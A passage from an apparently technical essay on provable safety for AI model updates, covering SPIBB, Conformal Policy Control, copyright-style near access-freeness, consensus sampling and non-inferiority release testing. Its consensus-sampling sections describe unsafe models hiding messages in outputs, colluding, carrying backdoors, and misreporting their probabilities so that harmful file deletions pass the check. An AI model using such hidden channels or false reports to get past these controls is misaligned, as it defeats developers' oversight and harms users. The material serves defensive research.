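With the log above and a threshold of 100, "delete files" is uncertain because it has only 50 records. The new policy must therefore keep the baseline's most harmful behavior, deleting files 5% of the time, and can only redistribute the other 95% between asking and compressing. A variant of SPIBB lets the new policy lower the probability of an uncertain action but not raise it, which would allow fewer deletions. *Safe Policy Improvement Approaches and their Limitations* (Scholl, Dietrich and colleagues, 2022) reports that this variant performs better in benchmarks but has no safety proof.

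For the strict version, the theorem states that with probability at least 1 − δ,

loss relative to the baseline ≤ [4V_max / (1 − γ)] · √( (2/N) · ln( 2 · S · A · 2^S / δ ) )

where S is the number of states, A is the number of actions and V_max is the largest possible value of a state. Simão and colleagues give a version that also subtracts the improvement found in the estimated environment, so a large estimated gain can offset the allowance for error.

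A useful guarantee requires a very large threshold. Scholl and colleagues calculate it for Wet Chicken, a simulation with 25 states and 5 actions in which a boat earns more reward the closer it stays to a waterfall without going over. With a discount of 0.95 and δ = 0.05, limiting the loss to 8 points requires about two million records of a state-action pair before SPIBB may change the policy there. Even then the guarantee is weak. The baseline scores 29.5, so the new policy is guaranteed only 21.5, while a boat that acts at random scores 20.7.

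Researchers who want good performance choose much lower thresholds, such as the 7 that Scholl and colleagues used for SPIBB on Wet Chicken. At that value, the theorem allows a loss of more than 4,000 points, although total rewards in the simulation lie between 0 and 80. SPIBB still protected far better against very bad outcomes than ordinary reinforcement learning, so copying the baseline is a sensible precaution. But at such thresholds, the evidence for its safety comes only from experiments. For a language model, almost every conversation is a state with few or no earlier records, so SPIBB in this form would copy the baseline nearly everywhere.

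SPIBB also needs the baseline's probabilities, which nobody knows when the baseline is a person. Simão and colleagues estimate them from how often each action appears in the data. They prove that the guarantee against the true baseline still holds, with a wider margin that shrinks as the number of recorded trajectories grows.

### Comparing the policies in every plausible environment

SPIBB approximates a more ambitious method, which Petrik and colleagues proposed in 2016. The developer considers every environment consistent with the data and finds the policy's largest shortfall against the baseline in any of them, called the robust baseline regret. For example, if there are two plausible environments, the baseline might score 40 in one and 70 in the other, while the new policy scores 45 and 72. The new policy is better in both environments, but comparing the two policies' ranges of scores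 wouldn't show this because the ranges overlap.

In this comparison, uncertainty that affects the new policy and the baseline equally cancels out. But Petrik and colleagues proved that even evaluating the regret of one policy is NP-complete, so no polynomial-time algorithm for it is known. SPIBB restricts the search to policies for which a bound is easier to prove.

### A safety proof that failed

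SPIBB's threshold is abrupt, since an action with 99 records may not change at all while one with 100 may change completely. *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping* (2019) replaced it with a budget. In each state, the new policy must satisfy

Σₐ e(x, a) · |new(a | x) − baseline(a | x)| ≤ budget

where the error e shrinks as the number of records grows. Small changes to uncertain actions and larger changes to well-recorded ones both fit within the budget. The paper presented the resulting Soft-SPIBB algorithms as provably safe, and Simão and colleagues repeated the claim in 2020.

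Scholl and colleagues showed in 2022 that the claim was wrong. The proof assumed that the average uncertainty about the next state and action is less than 1/γ times the uncertainty about the current ones. In their simple counterexample, a single starting state leads with equal probability to one of n final states. If the data contain N visits to the starting state, a typical final state has only N/n. Because uncertainty shrinks with the square root of the number of records, the average uncertainty at the next step is at least √n times the uncertainty at the start. With two final states, that factor is 1.41, which violates the assumption for any discount factor γ above 0.71. On a standard benchmark of random environments, the researchers also found no discount factor above 0.6 for which the assumption held everywhere.

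Their repair also requires that, in every state, the new policy's actions be at least as valuable on average as the baseline's, judged by the total rewards that followed each action in the data. If those observed totals are independent, the new policy loses at most budget × G_max/(1 − γ) with probability 1 − δ, where G_max is the largest possible total reward in absolute value. In Wet Chicken, a budget of 0.01 limits the loss to 8 points. SPIBB needed two million records per pair for the same margin.

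The repaired algorithm can improve on the baseline while keeping this guarantee, but it improves slowly as data is added. With 10,000 recorded steps, its average over the worst 1% of runs was 29.7, compared with the baseline's 29.5. With a million steps it reached 32.1, or 35.4 with an error estimate that accounts for how much the rewards vary. The best possible policy scores 43.1. The guarantee held in all 10,000 runs, which suggests that the guarantee is looser than it needs to be.

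The original Soft-SPIBB performed well in experiments, and slightly better than the provably safe version in the comparison by Scholl and colleagues, so these results could not have exposed the error in its proof. A reviewer who receives such a proof should therefore ask for each assumption to be checked in the environment where the developer will use the policy.

### Choosing the risk level first: Conformal Policy Control

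Conformal Policy Control, which Prinster and colleagues presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, finds how far a new policy may depart from a safe one without exceeding the level of risk, α, that the user will tolerate. Conformal methods use a sample of past cases to set a threshold that controls the expected error on the next case. Here the threshold is a cap on the likelihood ratio, and the developer would otherwise have to guess that cap.

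Let "safe" be the policy with the known record and "new" the optimized policy. The capped policy is

capped(a | x) = min( new(a | x), β · safe(a | x) ) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. In an invented example, the safe policy asks the user 90% of the time, compresses logs 9% of the time and deletes files 1% of the time. The new policy does so 20%, 50% and 30% of the time. Compressing does harm in 1% of cases, deleting in 20%, and asking in none.

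| β | Ask | Compress | Delete | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.22 or less (the safe policy) | 90% | 9% | 1% | 0.29% |
| 2 | 50% | 45% | 5% | 1.45% |
| 10 | 25% | 62.5% | 12.5% | 3.1% |
| 30 or more (the new policy) | 20% | 50% | 30% | 6.5% |

At β = 2, deletion is five times as likely as under the safe policy, because dividing by Z = 0.4 raises every capped probability. The factor M in the multiplicative guarantee is therefore β/Z, and a reviewer who uses β as M would understate the possible increase in harm.

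To choose β, the method needs calibration data, which are recorded actions of the safe policy that the developer did not use to train the new one, each labeled harmful or harmless. The method then proceeds as follows:

1. Start with the smallest β, which reproduces the safe policy.
2. Reweight the calibration data to estimate the capped policy's risk.
3. Add one imaginary case that has the worst possible outcome and the largest weight that any action could receive.
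4. If the weighted average is at most α, try the next larger β. Otherwise stop and use the last β that passed.

Suppose α is 2% and there are 1,000 calibration cases that match the averages in the table. At β = 2, the reweighted cases contribute 14.5 units of harm and the imaginary case contributes 5. The result is 19.5/1,005, or 1.94%, so β = 2 passes. With only 500 cases, the result would be 2.4%, and the method would have to choose a smaller β. With more data, the method can therefore choose a bolder policy at the same risk level.

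Starting the search from the safe end and stopping at the first failure limits bias in the choice of β. If the developer instead estimated the risk at every β and took the largest β that looked safe, the choice would favor values whose estimated risk was too low by chance.

The developer can apply the cap without retraining the new policy. At deployment, the system draws an action from the new policy and accepts it with probability min(1, β · safe/new), drawing again if it rejects the action. At β = 2, it accepts every proposal to ask, 36% of proposals to compress and about 7% of proposals to delete. It accepts 40% of proposals overall, so it needs 2.5 draws on average. A user who wants lower risk can recalibrate the same two policies, but the system will then reject more draws.

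### The guarantee and its assumptions

The theorem states that the expected loss on the next case is at most

α + max(α, B − α) · s

where B is the worst possible loss and s measures stability: the average proportional change in β if one calibration case were swapped for another. It holds for a finite dataset, and doesn't require the risk to rise steadily with β. But the second term can matter more than α. With B = 1 and s = 0.01, a target of 2% gives a guarantee of just under 3%, while a target of 1 in 10,000 gives a guarantee of about 1%. For rare harms, a reviewer needs to know s as well as α.

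Bounding the risk of a rare harm also requires many calibration cases. Even if none of them contains harm, the imaginary case raises the calculated risk by roughly the largest weight divided by the number of cases. If the largest weight is 5, keeping the calculated risk to 1 in 10,000 takes about 50,000 cases without harm.

The proof also rests on the following assumptions:

- The safe policy's true risk is at most α.
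- The new case comes from the same mix of situations as the calibration data.
- The developer can compute the probability of an action under each policy.
- The calibration weights are exact. In practice they are too expensive to compute, so Prinster and colleagues approximate them, and the theorem does not cover the approximation.

This guarantee holds only on average over situations and calibration datasets, so a particular calibration may produce a policy whose risk exceeds α, and one group of users may face more risk than another. SPIBB's guarantee, by contrast, holds with probability 1 − δ for the dataset the developer has.

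### Three experiments

The first experiment tests the conformal calculation without controlling a policy. Prinster and colleagues took GPT-3.5-Turbo's answers to medical questions, split into separate claims, and used a companion method to choose how confident the model had to be in a claim to keep it in the answer. They set targets from 0.5% to 10% for the share of remaining claims that were false. On average over 25 random splits of the data, the method met every target and kept at least as many true claims as the two methods they compared it with.

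The second experiment used policy control on a program that chose which examples to learn from next. The program learned most from uncertain examples, but these were also more likely to break an artificial constraint. On three datasets, about robot arms, noise from aircraft wings and medical spending, the method held violations to the 20% target while prediction errors fell. In some cases the controlled program ended with smaller errors than the uncontrolled one.

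The third experiment most resembles training a language model. A 14-million-parameter model proposed sequences of 32 tokens in an artificial version of protein design, in which some sequences are infeasible. Over repeated rounds of training, the share of infeasible proposals rose above 80% without control, while the method kept it near the level the researchers chose. Targets above 60% gave slightly better designs than no control, probably because the model wasted fewer attempts.

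These results show that the calibration can work when failures are common, but a tolerance of 20% or 60% is far above the 1 in 10,000 that a developer might want for destructive actions. The sequences were also short, whereas a coding agent may write thousands of tokens in one task. The likelihood ratio of an output that long can be so extreme that the system rejects almost everything the new policy proposes.

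### Why the result is an absolute risk level

A cap on the likelihood ratio alone limits a new policy's harm only relative to that of the safe policy. Conformal Policy Control gives an absolute guarantee by also using calibration data that record how often the safe policy did harm. It uses these labels to bound the safe policy's harm, and chooses the cap based on that bound.

Label quality therefore matters more than in a simple comparison. A monitor that misses half of all harmful actions can still be used to compare two models fairly, but here it would let the true risk reach about twice α. The baseline must also meet the target. If no β passes, the method of Prinster and colleagues returns the safe policy. If no β passes because the "safe" policy's own risk exceeds α, the system will keep running a policy that breaks the limit.

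Any existing policy can serve as the safe policy if the user sets α loosely enough. This makes the method widely usable, but the resulting guarantee may be too weak to justify deployment.

### What the proofs leave out

In most of this work, "safe" means that total reward does not fall. In *Smoothing Policies and Safe Policy Gradients*, Papini, Pirotta and Restelli (2019) choose the size of each update and the number of trials behind it so that, with high probability, no policy performs worse than the last. They explicitly assume that the reward accounts for all damage. If the reward doesn't weigh damage as the user would, a new policy can pass and still do more harm than the old one. Suppose the coding assistant earns 1 point for a finished task and loses 10 for a destroyed disk. A successor that finishes two more tasks in every 100 and destroys one more disk in every 1,000 gains an average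 of 0.01 points per task, so it counts as an improvement. Conformal Policy Control avoids this by measuring harm separately from reward, and a developer could do the same with SPIBB by setting the reward to the negative of the harm.

The proofs also assume that the future resembles the log. A log from personal laptops doesn't show the effects of deleting a file on a company's shared server, even if each policy acts there as it did on the laptops. Prinster and colleagues recommend monitoring for changes in the mix of situations and recalibrating when they occur. After such a change, the guarantee doesn't apply until the developer recalibrates.

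Importance weighting cannot account for actions that the baseline never took, because there are no data on them. If the new policy in the first table also reformatted the disk in 1 case out of 1,000, the estimate would leave out the effect of those cases. Scholl and colleagues found that DUIPI, an algorithm that lowers the estimated value of uncertain actions, sometimes chose actions that were absent from the data. They added a rule that avoids such actions wherever possible, and its performance improved greatly.

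SPIBB and Conformal Policy Control assign zero probability to any action that has zero probability under the baseline. This keeps the guarantee sound, but it also rules out new abilities, which may be the reason for building a successor. To use a new ability, the developer needs evidence from running the new model itself, in tests or under supervision.

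## Using several reference models when none is fully trusted

KL anchors, quantilizers and Conformal Policy Control all start from a single reference, so a hidden fault in that reference can pass to whatever the developer builds on it. Sometimes a developer has several models and good reason to think most of them are safe, but doesn't know which. The developer can still combine them into a system that is guaranteed to be nearly as safe as the safest of them. The idea comes from research on copyright.

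### Near access-freeness

A language model may reproduce a copyrighted text that it memorized in training. Vyas, Kakade and Barak (2023), in *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models*, compare such a model with one that cannot have memorized the text. For each copyrighted work C, let safe_C be a model trained without access to C. A model p is k-near access-free if, for every prompt x and every work C,

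Δ( p(· | x) ‖ safe_C(· | x) ) ≤ k

where Δ measures divergence. In the strict version, Δ is the largest value of log₂(p/safe_C) over all outputs. This makes the definition a likelihood-ratio cap of 2^k, so

P(p copies C) ≤ 2^k × P(safe_C copies C)

A model that has never seen a long poem has almost no chance of writing it. A model held to k = 3 has at most eight times that chance, which is still negligible.

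Training a separate safe model for every work would be impractical, so Vyas and colleagues use two:

1. Split the training data in half, so that each work appears in only one half.
2. Train one model on each half, giving q₁ and q₂.
3. Give each output the lower of its two probabilities, then divide by the total, Z, so that the probabilities add up to 1.

The combined model gives each output the lower of the two models' probabilities, divided by Z so that the results sum to 1. Neither model is safe for every work, but at least one is safe for any given work, and the lower probability never exceeds that model's. Dividing by Z raises the probabilities by a factor of 1/Z, so the combined model's probability is at most 2^k times the safe model's, where k = log₂(1/Z). In one example, each model outputs a different memorized text half the time, and the two otherwise behave identically. The combined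 model never outputs either text, and k is at most 1 bit.

They also tested a variant on a set of small images to which they had added many copies of two pictures. The variant draws from a model trained on everything and rejects an output if its probability is too far above what either half-model gives it. It rejected 3.5% of outputs, and none of the 2,000 images they then sampled was a copy. The formal bound was much weaker than this result, since k was about 501 bits.

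### Copying within the bound

Aloni Cohen's *Blameless Users in a Clean Room* (2025) proves that the two-model construction can still produce verbatim copies. Suppose that training stores each work under a short description of its ideas, and a user enters one of these descriptions. The model that saw the work outputs it with probability 1, so it gives every other output probability 0. The other model gives the work a probability of, say, 10^(−30). The work is therefore the only output left, and dividing by Z raises its probability from 10^(−30) to 1. The theorem still holds, but k is about 100 bits for this prompt, so the bound does not rule out the copy.

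Using the same k for all prompts rules out this case, but each answer can still leak up to k bits. Cohen proves that, for any k above zero, a model can satisfy the definition and still let a user reconstruct its whole training set over many queries. Cohen's alternative definition covers everything a user does with the model. If the user would probably not have copied a work using a model trained without it, they must also be unlikely to copy it using the real model. Differentially private training, which limits the influence of any single training item, meets this requirement if no protected expression appears in more than one item. Cohen calls building such a dataset for pretraining a large model "hopeless".

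Other researchers have looked for more practical methods. *Strong Copyright Protection for Language Models via Adaptive Model Fusion* (2024) generates text that stays about equally likely under both models. In the paper's sample outputs, the original construction reproduced substantially more memorized text than this method did. *Anchored Decoding* (He, Hayase and colleagues, 2026) returns to a single reference model, trained only on openly licensed text. It blends this model with a stronger one, within a divergence budget for each token, and closes up to 75% of the measured gap in copying between the two.

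Vijayavallabh (2026) replies in *What Does a Copyright Budget Certify?* that such a budget often certifies nothing. A budget of K nats gives no protection to a passage whose probability under the safe model is e^(−K) or more. At 3 nats per token, a 200-token answer has a budget of 600 nats, but about 160 is enough to remove protection from a typical 50-token passage. At this published setting, the budget was too large to protect any of the 758 passages tested. Choosing among 64 drafts from the safe model (best-of-n sampling) uses only 4.2 nats at any length, but the safe model must be able to do the task.

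### Consensus sampling

Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, extend the approach from copyright to any harmful output, including harms that nobody can detect by inspection. An image can hide a secret message, for example, while looking entirely ordinary. They assume that s of the k models are safe and allow an adversary to control the rest. A combined system q is R-robust if, for every set U of outputs,

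q(U) ≤ R × average of the s lowest values among p₁(U), …, p_k(U)

Nobody has to define U in advance, and the s safest models can differ from one harm to another. If models A and B seldom delete files, and models B and C seldom leak passwords, a system with s = 2 has a useful bound on both harms.

Choosing a model at random for each answer does not meet this standard. If one of three models always does harm, the mixture does harm at least a third of the time. Taking the median of the three models' probabilities for each output works better, because one bad model cannot push the median outside the range set by the other two. Kalai and colleagues prove that, once the medians are rescaled to sum to 1, the resulting model's risk is at most the sum of the safe models' risks divided by their overlap. The overlap is the sum, over all outputs, of the lowest probability any safe model gives that output.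 It is 1 for identical models and 0 for models with no outputs in common.

No efficient way to sample from the median is known, so they use a loop:

1. Pick one of the k models at random and draw an answer from it.
2. Compute the answer's probability under every model.
3. Accept the answer with probability (average of the s lowest) / (average of all k).
4. After a rejection, start again. After R rejections, abstain.

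The chance that a round outputs a given answer is exactly the average of its s lowest probabilities across the models. That is at most its average probability under the s safest models, whichever those are. Each round therefore adds at most the average risk of the s safest models, and R rounds add at most R times that. The chance of abstaining is (1 − Z)^R, where Z is now the average of the s lowest probabilities, summed over all outputs.

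### Three models and a full disk

Suppose three models, A, B and C, can each run the coding assistant when a disk is full. A and B are fairly safe, C is very likely to delete files, and the developer knows only that at least two of the three are safe (s = 2).

| Action | A | B | C | Random model | Median, rescaled | Average of two lowest | Chance of acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask the user | 50% | 40% | 5% | 31.7% | 44.4% | 22.5% | 71% |
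| Compress old logs | 30% | 40% | 5% | 25.0% | 33.3% | 17.5% | 70% |
| Move files elsewhere | 19% | 19% | 0% | 12.7% | 21.1% | 9.5% | 75% |
| Delete files | 1% | 1% | 90% | 30.7% | 1.1% | 1.0% | 3.3% |

The averages of the two lowest add up to Z = 50.5%. More rounds mean fewer abstentions and a weaker guarantee:

| Rounds (R) | Abstains | Deletes files | Guaranteed limit on deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
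| 1 | 49.5% | 1.0% | 1% |
| 2 | 24.5% | 1.5% | 2% |
| 5 | 3.0% | 1.9% | 5% |

The result is very different if the safe models disagree. Suppose A asks 99% of the time and deletes 1%, B compresses 99% of the time and deletes 1%, and C always deletes. Deletion is now the only action that at least two models ever take, so every answer the system gives is a deletion. With five rounds, it abstains 95.1% of the time and deletes 4.9%, staying within the 5% limit only because it abstains so often. Kalai and colleagues prove that a rule that never abstains cannot guarantee a factor better than 1/Z. Here 1/Z is 100, so a 1% risk gives a bound of 100%, which rules nothing out. Cohen's counterexample works the same way, since the copyright construction also rescales whatever small overlap is left.

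### Experiments with hidden messages

Kalai and colleagues first tested the method on random strings of 64 bits. One safe source was uniform, and the other produced 1s 52% of the time. The unsafe source hid a message of 1 to 16 bits at secret positions. In 20,000 trials per setting, the method suppressed longer messages more strongly, as expected, because a uniform source produces a given 1-bit message half the time by chance but a given 16-bit message only once in 65,536 strings. More rounds reduced abstention. For the longest message, the formula gives an abstention rate of about 56% with one round and 6% with five.

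The other experiment used an open image model, Janus-Pro-7B, and 30 prompts. Two sources were ordinary copies of the model, and the third hid a fictitious 20-digit credit card number in each image. A randomly chosen source would be the unsafe one a third of the time. Consensus sampling never returned an image with a hidden number, and it abstained on 37% of prompts with one round, 23% with two, 10% with three and none with four. With only 30 prompts, the data are consistent with an unsafe rate of up to 12%.

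This was an easy test. The two safe sources were the same model, so they overlapped completely, and the unsafe source gave all its probability to its own image. Kalai and colleagues describe it as a sanity check.

They also prove that one answer can leak at most log₂(R + 1) bits from the unsafe models. With R = 4 that is 2.3 bits, far short of the 67 bits in the card number. But leaks add up, and after 29 answers the bound no longer rules out leaking the whole number.

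### What the guarantee needs

At least s models must be safe on the given prompt. If B also deleted files 90% of the time, the two safest models would have an average risk of 45.5%, and the bound would be useless. Setting s = 1 requires only one safe model, but then a single bad model can force the system to abstain every time by assigning zero probability to every output the others produce. The limit on abstention that Kalai and colleagues prove requires a majority of the models to be safe.

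The safe models must also overlap, which is difficult for long answers. Suppose one model chooses between two equally good phrasings with probabilities of 60% and 40%, and another model with 40% and 60%. Their overlap is 80% for one such choice but only about 4% for 100 independent choices. Kalai and colleagues suggest restricting the method to short or tightly specified answers, or having large models pass brief hints to a small trusted model that writes the answer. A coding agent could apply consensus sampling to its next command instead of to a whole program.

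The developer needs every model's true output probabilities. In the first disk example, suppose C proposes deletion 90% of the time but its reported probability is 1%. All three reported probabilities then agree, the system accepts every proposed deletion, and a single round has a 30.7% chance of deleting files. The developer can avoid this by running the models directly from their weights, but many companies offer their models only as a service.

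### Failures that the models share

The method also depends on the models not failing together. If each of three models has a 5% chance of being unsafe, the chance that two or more are unsafe is 0.7% when the faults are independent and 5% when they always coincide. Two models fine-tuned from the same weights may inherit the same hidden fault, so counting them as independent references would be a mistake.

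Models from different companies also make similar mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time on one leaderboard and 60% on another, about double the baseline rates or more. Agreement was higher for models from the same developer and for more accurate models. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between their errors. It suggests overlapping training data, similar training from human feedback and similar architectures as causes.

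Some of this agreement may be superficial. Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, found that, apart from overall skill, the largest pattern shared by 24 models was a preference among answer letters, and that this pattern depended on one small model. Such a preference could inflate agreement on multiple-choice tests, but it can't explain correlated forecasts, which have no answer letters. None of these studies measured harmful behavior, so a developer should run all the reference models on the same dangerous prompts and count how often they fail on the same prompt.

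Kalai and colleagues expect the method to work better against backdoors than against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safety training. With three models and s = 2, an attacker would have to plant the same backdoor in two of them, whereas some jailbreaks already work on many models. Training the models differently makes shared faults less likely but also tends to reduce overlap.

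### Reliable Consensus Sampling

*Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) argues that consensus sampling is impractical because it abstains often, and proposes Reliable Consensus Sampling, which always returns an answer. After R rejections, the algorithm takes the rejected answers that had the highest chances of acceptance and returns the one with the largest total probability under the k − s models that assign it the highest probabilities.

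The paper proves that the risk is at most

R × (average risk of the safe models) + (1 − Z)^R × ρ

where ρ is the chance that this last step returns a harmful answer. It calls the second term negligible because (1 − Z)^R shrinks as R grows. But (1 − Z)^R is also the abstention rate of ordinary consensus sampling, which averaged 72% in the paper's main experiments. These simulated safe and unsafe models from the outputs of three Qwen models and recorded which kind of model each answer came from:

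| Setting | Method | From safe models | No answer | From unsafe models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe minority | Consensus sampling | 20.4% | 71.8% | 7.8% |
| Unsafe minority | Reliable version | 82.9% | 0% | 17.1% |
| Unsafe models collude | Consensus sampling | 1.5% | 83.0% | 15.6% |
| Unsafe models collude | Reliable version | 67.9% | 0% | 32.1% |

The paper reports a fivefold increase in its "safe rate", the share of prompts answered by a safe model. This measure counts an abstention as a failure. The share of each method's answers that came from safe models also rose, from 72% to 83% when a minority of models were unsafe and from 9% to 68% when models colluded. But users also received about twice as many answers from unsafe models.

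When the safe models disagree, the difference can be much larger. In the disk example where A asks, B compresses and C deletes, ordinary consensus sampling with five rounds deletes files 4.9% of the time. The reliable version deletes them about 87% of the time, because it returns a deletion whenever any of the five draws is a deletion. The reliable version is therefore a reasonable choice when a missing answer does more damage than a bad one, which is seldom true of destructive actions.

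### One reference or several

A developer with one capable reference and good evidence of its safety should use that reference. Best-of-n sampling from it gives the same kind of cap on risk, never abstains and doesn't depend on overlap between models. Several references are worth the extra computation when the developer cannot vouch for any one of them, their faults are likely to be independent, and the system can do something safe when it abstains, such as ask the user. The harm should also be one that safe models almost never cause, since the guarantee allows up to R times their risk.

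A high abstention rate means that the models seldom support the same answers. It doesn't show that the prompt is dangerous or that any model is unsafe. Comparing the models in pairs helps find the cause. In the first disk example, A and B overlap by 90%, but each overlaps with C by only 11%, so the developer should investigate C. If every pair has a low overlap, the task may allow too many good answers. Raising R would reduce abstention but also loosen the guarantee in proportion.

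A low abstention rate is no evidence of safety either, since three copies of the same unsafe model would never abstain.

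## Testing a new release against the old one

A developer can also support the claim that a new model is no worse than the old one by running both on the same cases and looking for anything that got worse. Software engineers call this regression testing. It requires only the models' outputs, not their probabilities, and it can cover abilities that the old model never had.

### The release procedure

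The slice-wise requirement of Zhang and colleagues comes with a procedure for release decisions. For the coding assistant, it would work as follows:

1. Keep the exact old assistant and its recorded answers, both for comparison and as a fallback.
2. Before seeing any test results, fix the slices (such as ordinary code and database administration), the score for each, the margin by which each score may fall, and the acceptable chance of a wrong release.
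3. Use development data to train, tune and compare as many candidates as necessary. Then choose one and freeze it.
4. Run the old assistant and the frozen candidate on the same fresh cases, and record the difference in score on each case.
5. For each slice, test whether the candidate is worse by less than the margin.
6. Release the candidate if it passes on every slice. Otherwise, keep the old assistant.

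If the candidate fails, the developer may repair it, but testing it again is a new attempt and needs either fresh cases or a plan for repeated testing made in advance. Reusing the cases that exposed the failure would let the developer fit the candidate to them.

The acceptable chance of a wrong release, often 5%, limits how often the procedure releases a candidate that breaks a margin, but the share of released models that break one can be much higher. Suppose 90 of 100 candidates are harmful and 5% of those pass, or 4.5 on average. If the other 10 are safe but only 24% of them pass because the test has too few cases, that adds 2.4. About two-thirds of the released models would then be harmful, even though the test worked as designed.

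### Three rules that sound alike

A developer who reports that testing "found no regression" could have used any of three rules. Let d be the measured change in score on a slice, where a negative value means that the candidate did worse. Let s be the standard error of d, and let z be 1.645, the usual value for a 5% error rate. The developer releases the candidate if:

- Point estimate: d ≥ −margin
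- No harm detected: d + z·s ≥ −margin
- Non-inferiority shown: d − z·s ≥ −margin

In Zhang and colleagues' example, the candidate's true loss is 0.20, four times the margin of 0.05, and the standard error is 0.10. The table also includes the point-estimate rule and a test with twice the standard error.

| Rule | Harmful release, standard error 0.10 | Harmful release, standard error 0.20 |
|---|---|---|
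| Point estimate | 6.7% | 23% |
| No harm detected | 55.8% | 81% |
| Non-inferiority shown | 0.083% | 0.83% |

Under the second rule, a developer can make a harmful model easier to release by testing it less. Non-inferiority testing removes that incentive by reversing the burden of proof. *Suitability Filter* (Pouget, Yaghini and colleagues, 2025) explains that the null hypothesis in such a test is that the new method is inferior, whereas most tests assume no difference. Failing the test doesn't prove that the candidate is worse, so the paper's own tool, which checks whether a classifier's accuracy has dropped on a user's data, returns either "suitable" or "inconclusive".

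### Many slices and many candidates

Zhang and colleagues then simulated a candidate that was safely within its margin on every slice but one. They used 512 cases per slice and aimed for an error rate of at most 5%. These are the percentages of trials in which each rule released the candidate:

| Rule | 1 slice | 8 slices | 32 slices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point estimate | 41.2% | 40.6% | 40.9% |
| No harm detected | 92.7% | 98.9% | 99.7% |
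| Non-inferiority shown | 2.9% | 2.6% | 2.6% |

Any one of these releases would have done little damage beyond what the developer had agreed to tolerate, since the loss on the bad slice was 0.022 and the margin was 0.02. But the rule that tests for harm misses more real harm as slices are added, because avoiding false alarms across 32 slices requires much stronger evidence on each one.

The non-inferiority test needs no correction for testing multiple slices, because a candidate must pass on every slice to be released. A harmful candidate breaks the margin on at least one slice, and a test at the 5% level has at most a 5% chance of passing it there. Testing more slices can't raise the risk of releasing it, even if the results on different slices are correlated.

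Testing more slices makes it harder to release a good model. In the same simulation, a candidate that was slightly better than the old model on every slice passed 96% of the time with one slice, 69% with eight and 24% with 32. With 2,048 cases per slice, it passed almost every time. A developer who divided the 5% by 32 anyway would have released almost none of these candidates at 512 cases per slice.

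Testing several candidates requires a correction, because each test gives a harmful model another chance to pass by luck and be released. Zhang and colleagues simulated 100 candidates, all slightly beyond the margin. When they tested each at the 5% level and released any that passed, a harmful model was released in 97.5% of trials. Dividing the 5% by the number of candidates reduced this to 3.0%. Alternatively, the developer can fix the order of the candidates in advance, test each at the full 5% level, and stop at the first failure. Choosing one candidate on separate development data, as in the procedure above, avoids the problem because only that candidate is tested.

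### How many cases the test needs

For scores with a known range, Zhang and colleagues give a number of cases per slice that is always enough:

n ≥ [W² / (2γ²)] · ( √ln(1/α) + √ln(K/β) )²

Here W is the width of the range of possible differences, K is the number of slices, α is the acceptable chance of releasing a harmful candidate, and β is the acceptable chance of rejecting a good one. The distance from failing, γ, is the candidate's true change in score plus the margin. If the candidate is exactly as good as the old model and the margin is 0.02, then γ = 0.02.

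If scores run from 0 to 1, differences run from −1 to 1 and W is 2. With eight slices, a 5% error rate and 80% power (β = 0.2), the calculation is

n ≥ 5,000 · (1.73 + 1.92)² ≈ 66,700 cases per slice

With eight slices, the test needs about 533,000 cases in all, or about 67,000 per slice, and both models have to answer every one. Doubling the distance from failing, from 0.02 to 0.04, cuts the number to about 16,700 per slice. If the distance stays at 0.02, going from eight slices to 32 raises the number per slice only to about 79,300, but it raises the total to 2.5 million.

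The formula is conservative because it uses only the range of the scores and doesn't account for how often the two models agree. If answers are simply right or wrong and the models differ on 5% of cases, the usual normal approximation gives about 1,600 cases per slice. Many developers could test that many, but the guarantee then holds only approximately. This smaller number depends on giving both models the same cases. Zhang and colleagues constructed an example in which the two models shared most of their random variation. In that example, using the same cases instead of separate ones made the variance of the measured difference about 200 times smaller.

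Related cases provide less information than the same number of independent ones. If the coding tasks come in groups of ten, each from a single project, and the differences within a group have a correlation of 0.1, the variance is 1.9 times as high and the developer needs nearly twice as many tasks. In *Beyond Point Estimates*, Hong, Lim and Bae (2026) develop a non-inferiority test for such grouped data and a way to plan the sample size from a small pilot study. In their simulations, methods that ignored the grouping underestimated the uncertainty.

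Rare harms still require large tests. Bounding one model's rate at about 1 in 10,000 took 30,000 tasks without a failure, and comparing two models at that level takes far more. If the old and new assistants both have a true rate of 1 in 10,000, the margin is 0.5 in 10,000, and their failures occur on unrelated tasks, each must be run on about 495,000 tasks to give the new one an 80% chance of passing. The range-based formula gives 7.2 billion, so it is useless here. Developers can use fewer tasks by testing situations that provoke the harm more often, but the result then applies to those situations and not to ordinary use.

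### Updates that had no chance of passing

Zhang and colleagues also tried the procedure on real data, with small neural networks that recognize handwritten digits. Each of the ten digits was a slice with a margin of 0.03. They trained an old model, continued its training, and made candidates by blending the old and new weights. In five runs, the continued training used only the digits 0 to 4, and the fully updated model's accuracy fell from 94.8% to 73.0%. In the other five, it used all ten digits, and accuracy rose to 95.9%. The procedure kept the old model in all ten runs.

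The test had only 35 to 37 cases per digit. With so few, the statistical allowance for error was about 0.41, so a candidate had to score about 0.38 higher than the old model on every digit to pass. The old model was already right more than 90% of the time, so even a perfect candidate would have failed. The test would have needed about 6,700 cases per digit to bring the allowance below the margin.

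The fallback worked, but the experiment certified no upgrades, and Zhang and colleagues say they have not shown the method to be practical for large language models. A developer should therefore work out before testing whether a good candidate could pass. If it couldn't, somebody at a company with a launch date will probably override the test.

### BRIDGE, a gate that demands improvement

Collecting fresh data is the main burden of this procedure. *BRIDGE* (Sunaryono, 2026) proposes an acceptance gate that reuses labeled data the developer already has. The gate splits the data into three parts, chooses the best update using two of them, and scores that update on the third, repeating this until each part has been used once for scoring. It then resamples the pooled results 20,000 times and accepts the update only if the 5th percentile of the gain is above 0.005. If it is, the gate repeats the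 selection on all three parts to choose the final update.

Sunaryono compared BRIDGE with the common practice of accepting any update that scores higher on validation data. A "false improvement" was an accepted update that did no better than the old model on data held out from the start. Across five collections of datasets, 12.5% to 25.6% of the updates accepted under the common practice were false improvements, compared with 0% to 1.7% under BRIDGE. Under the common practice, the share was highest for small gains, at 38% to 64% when the validation gain was half a percentage point or less.

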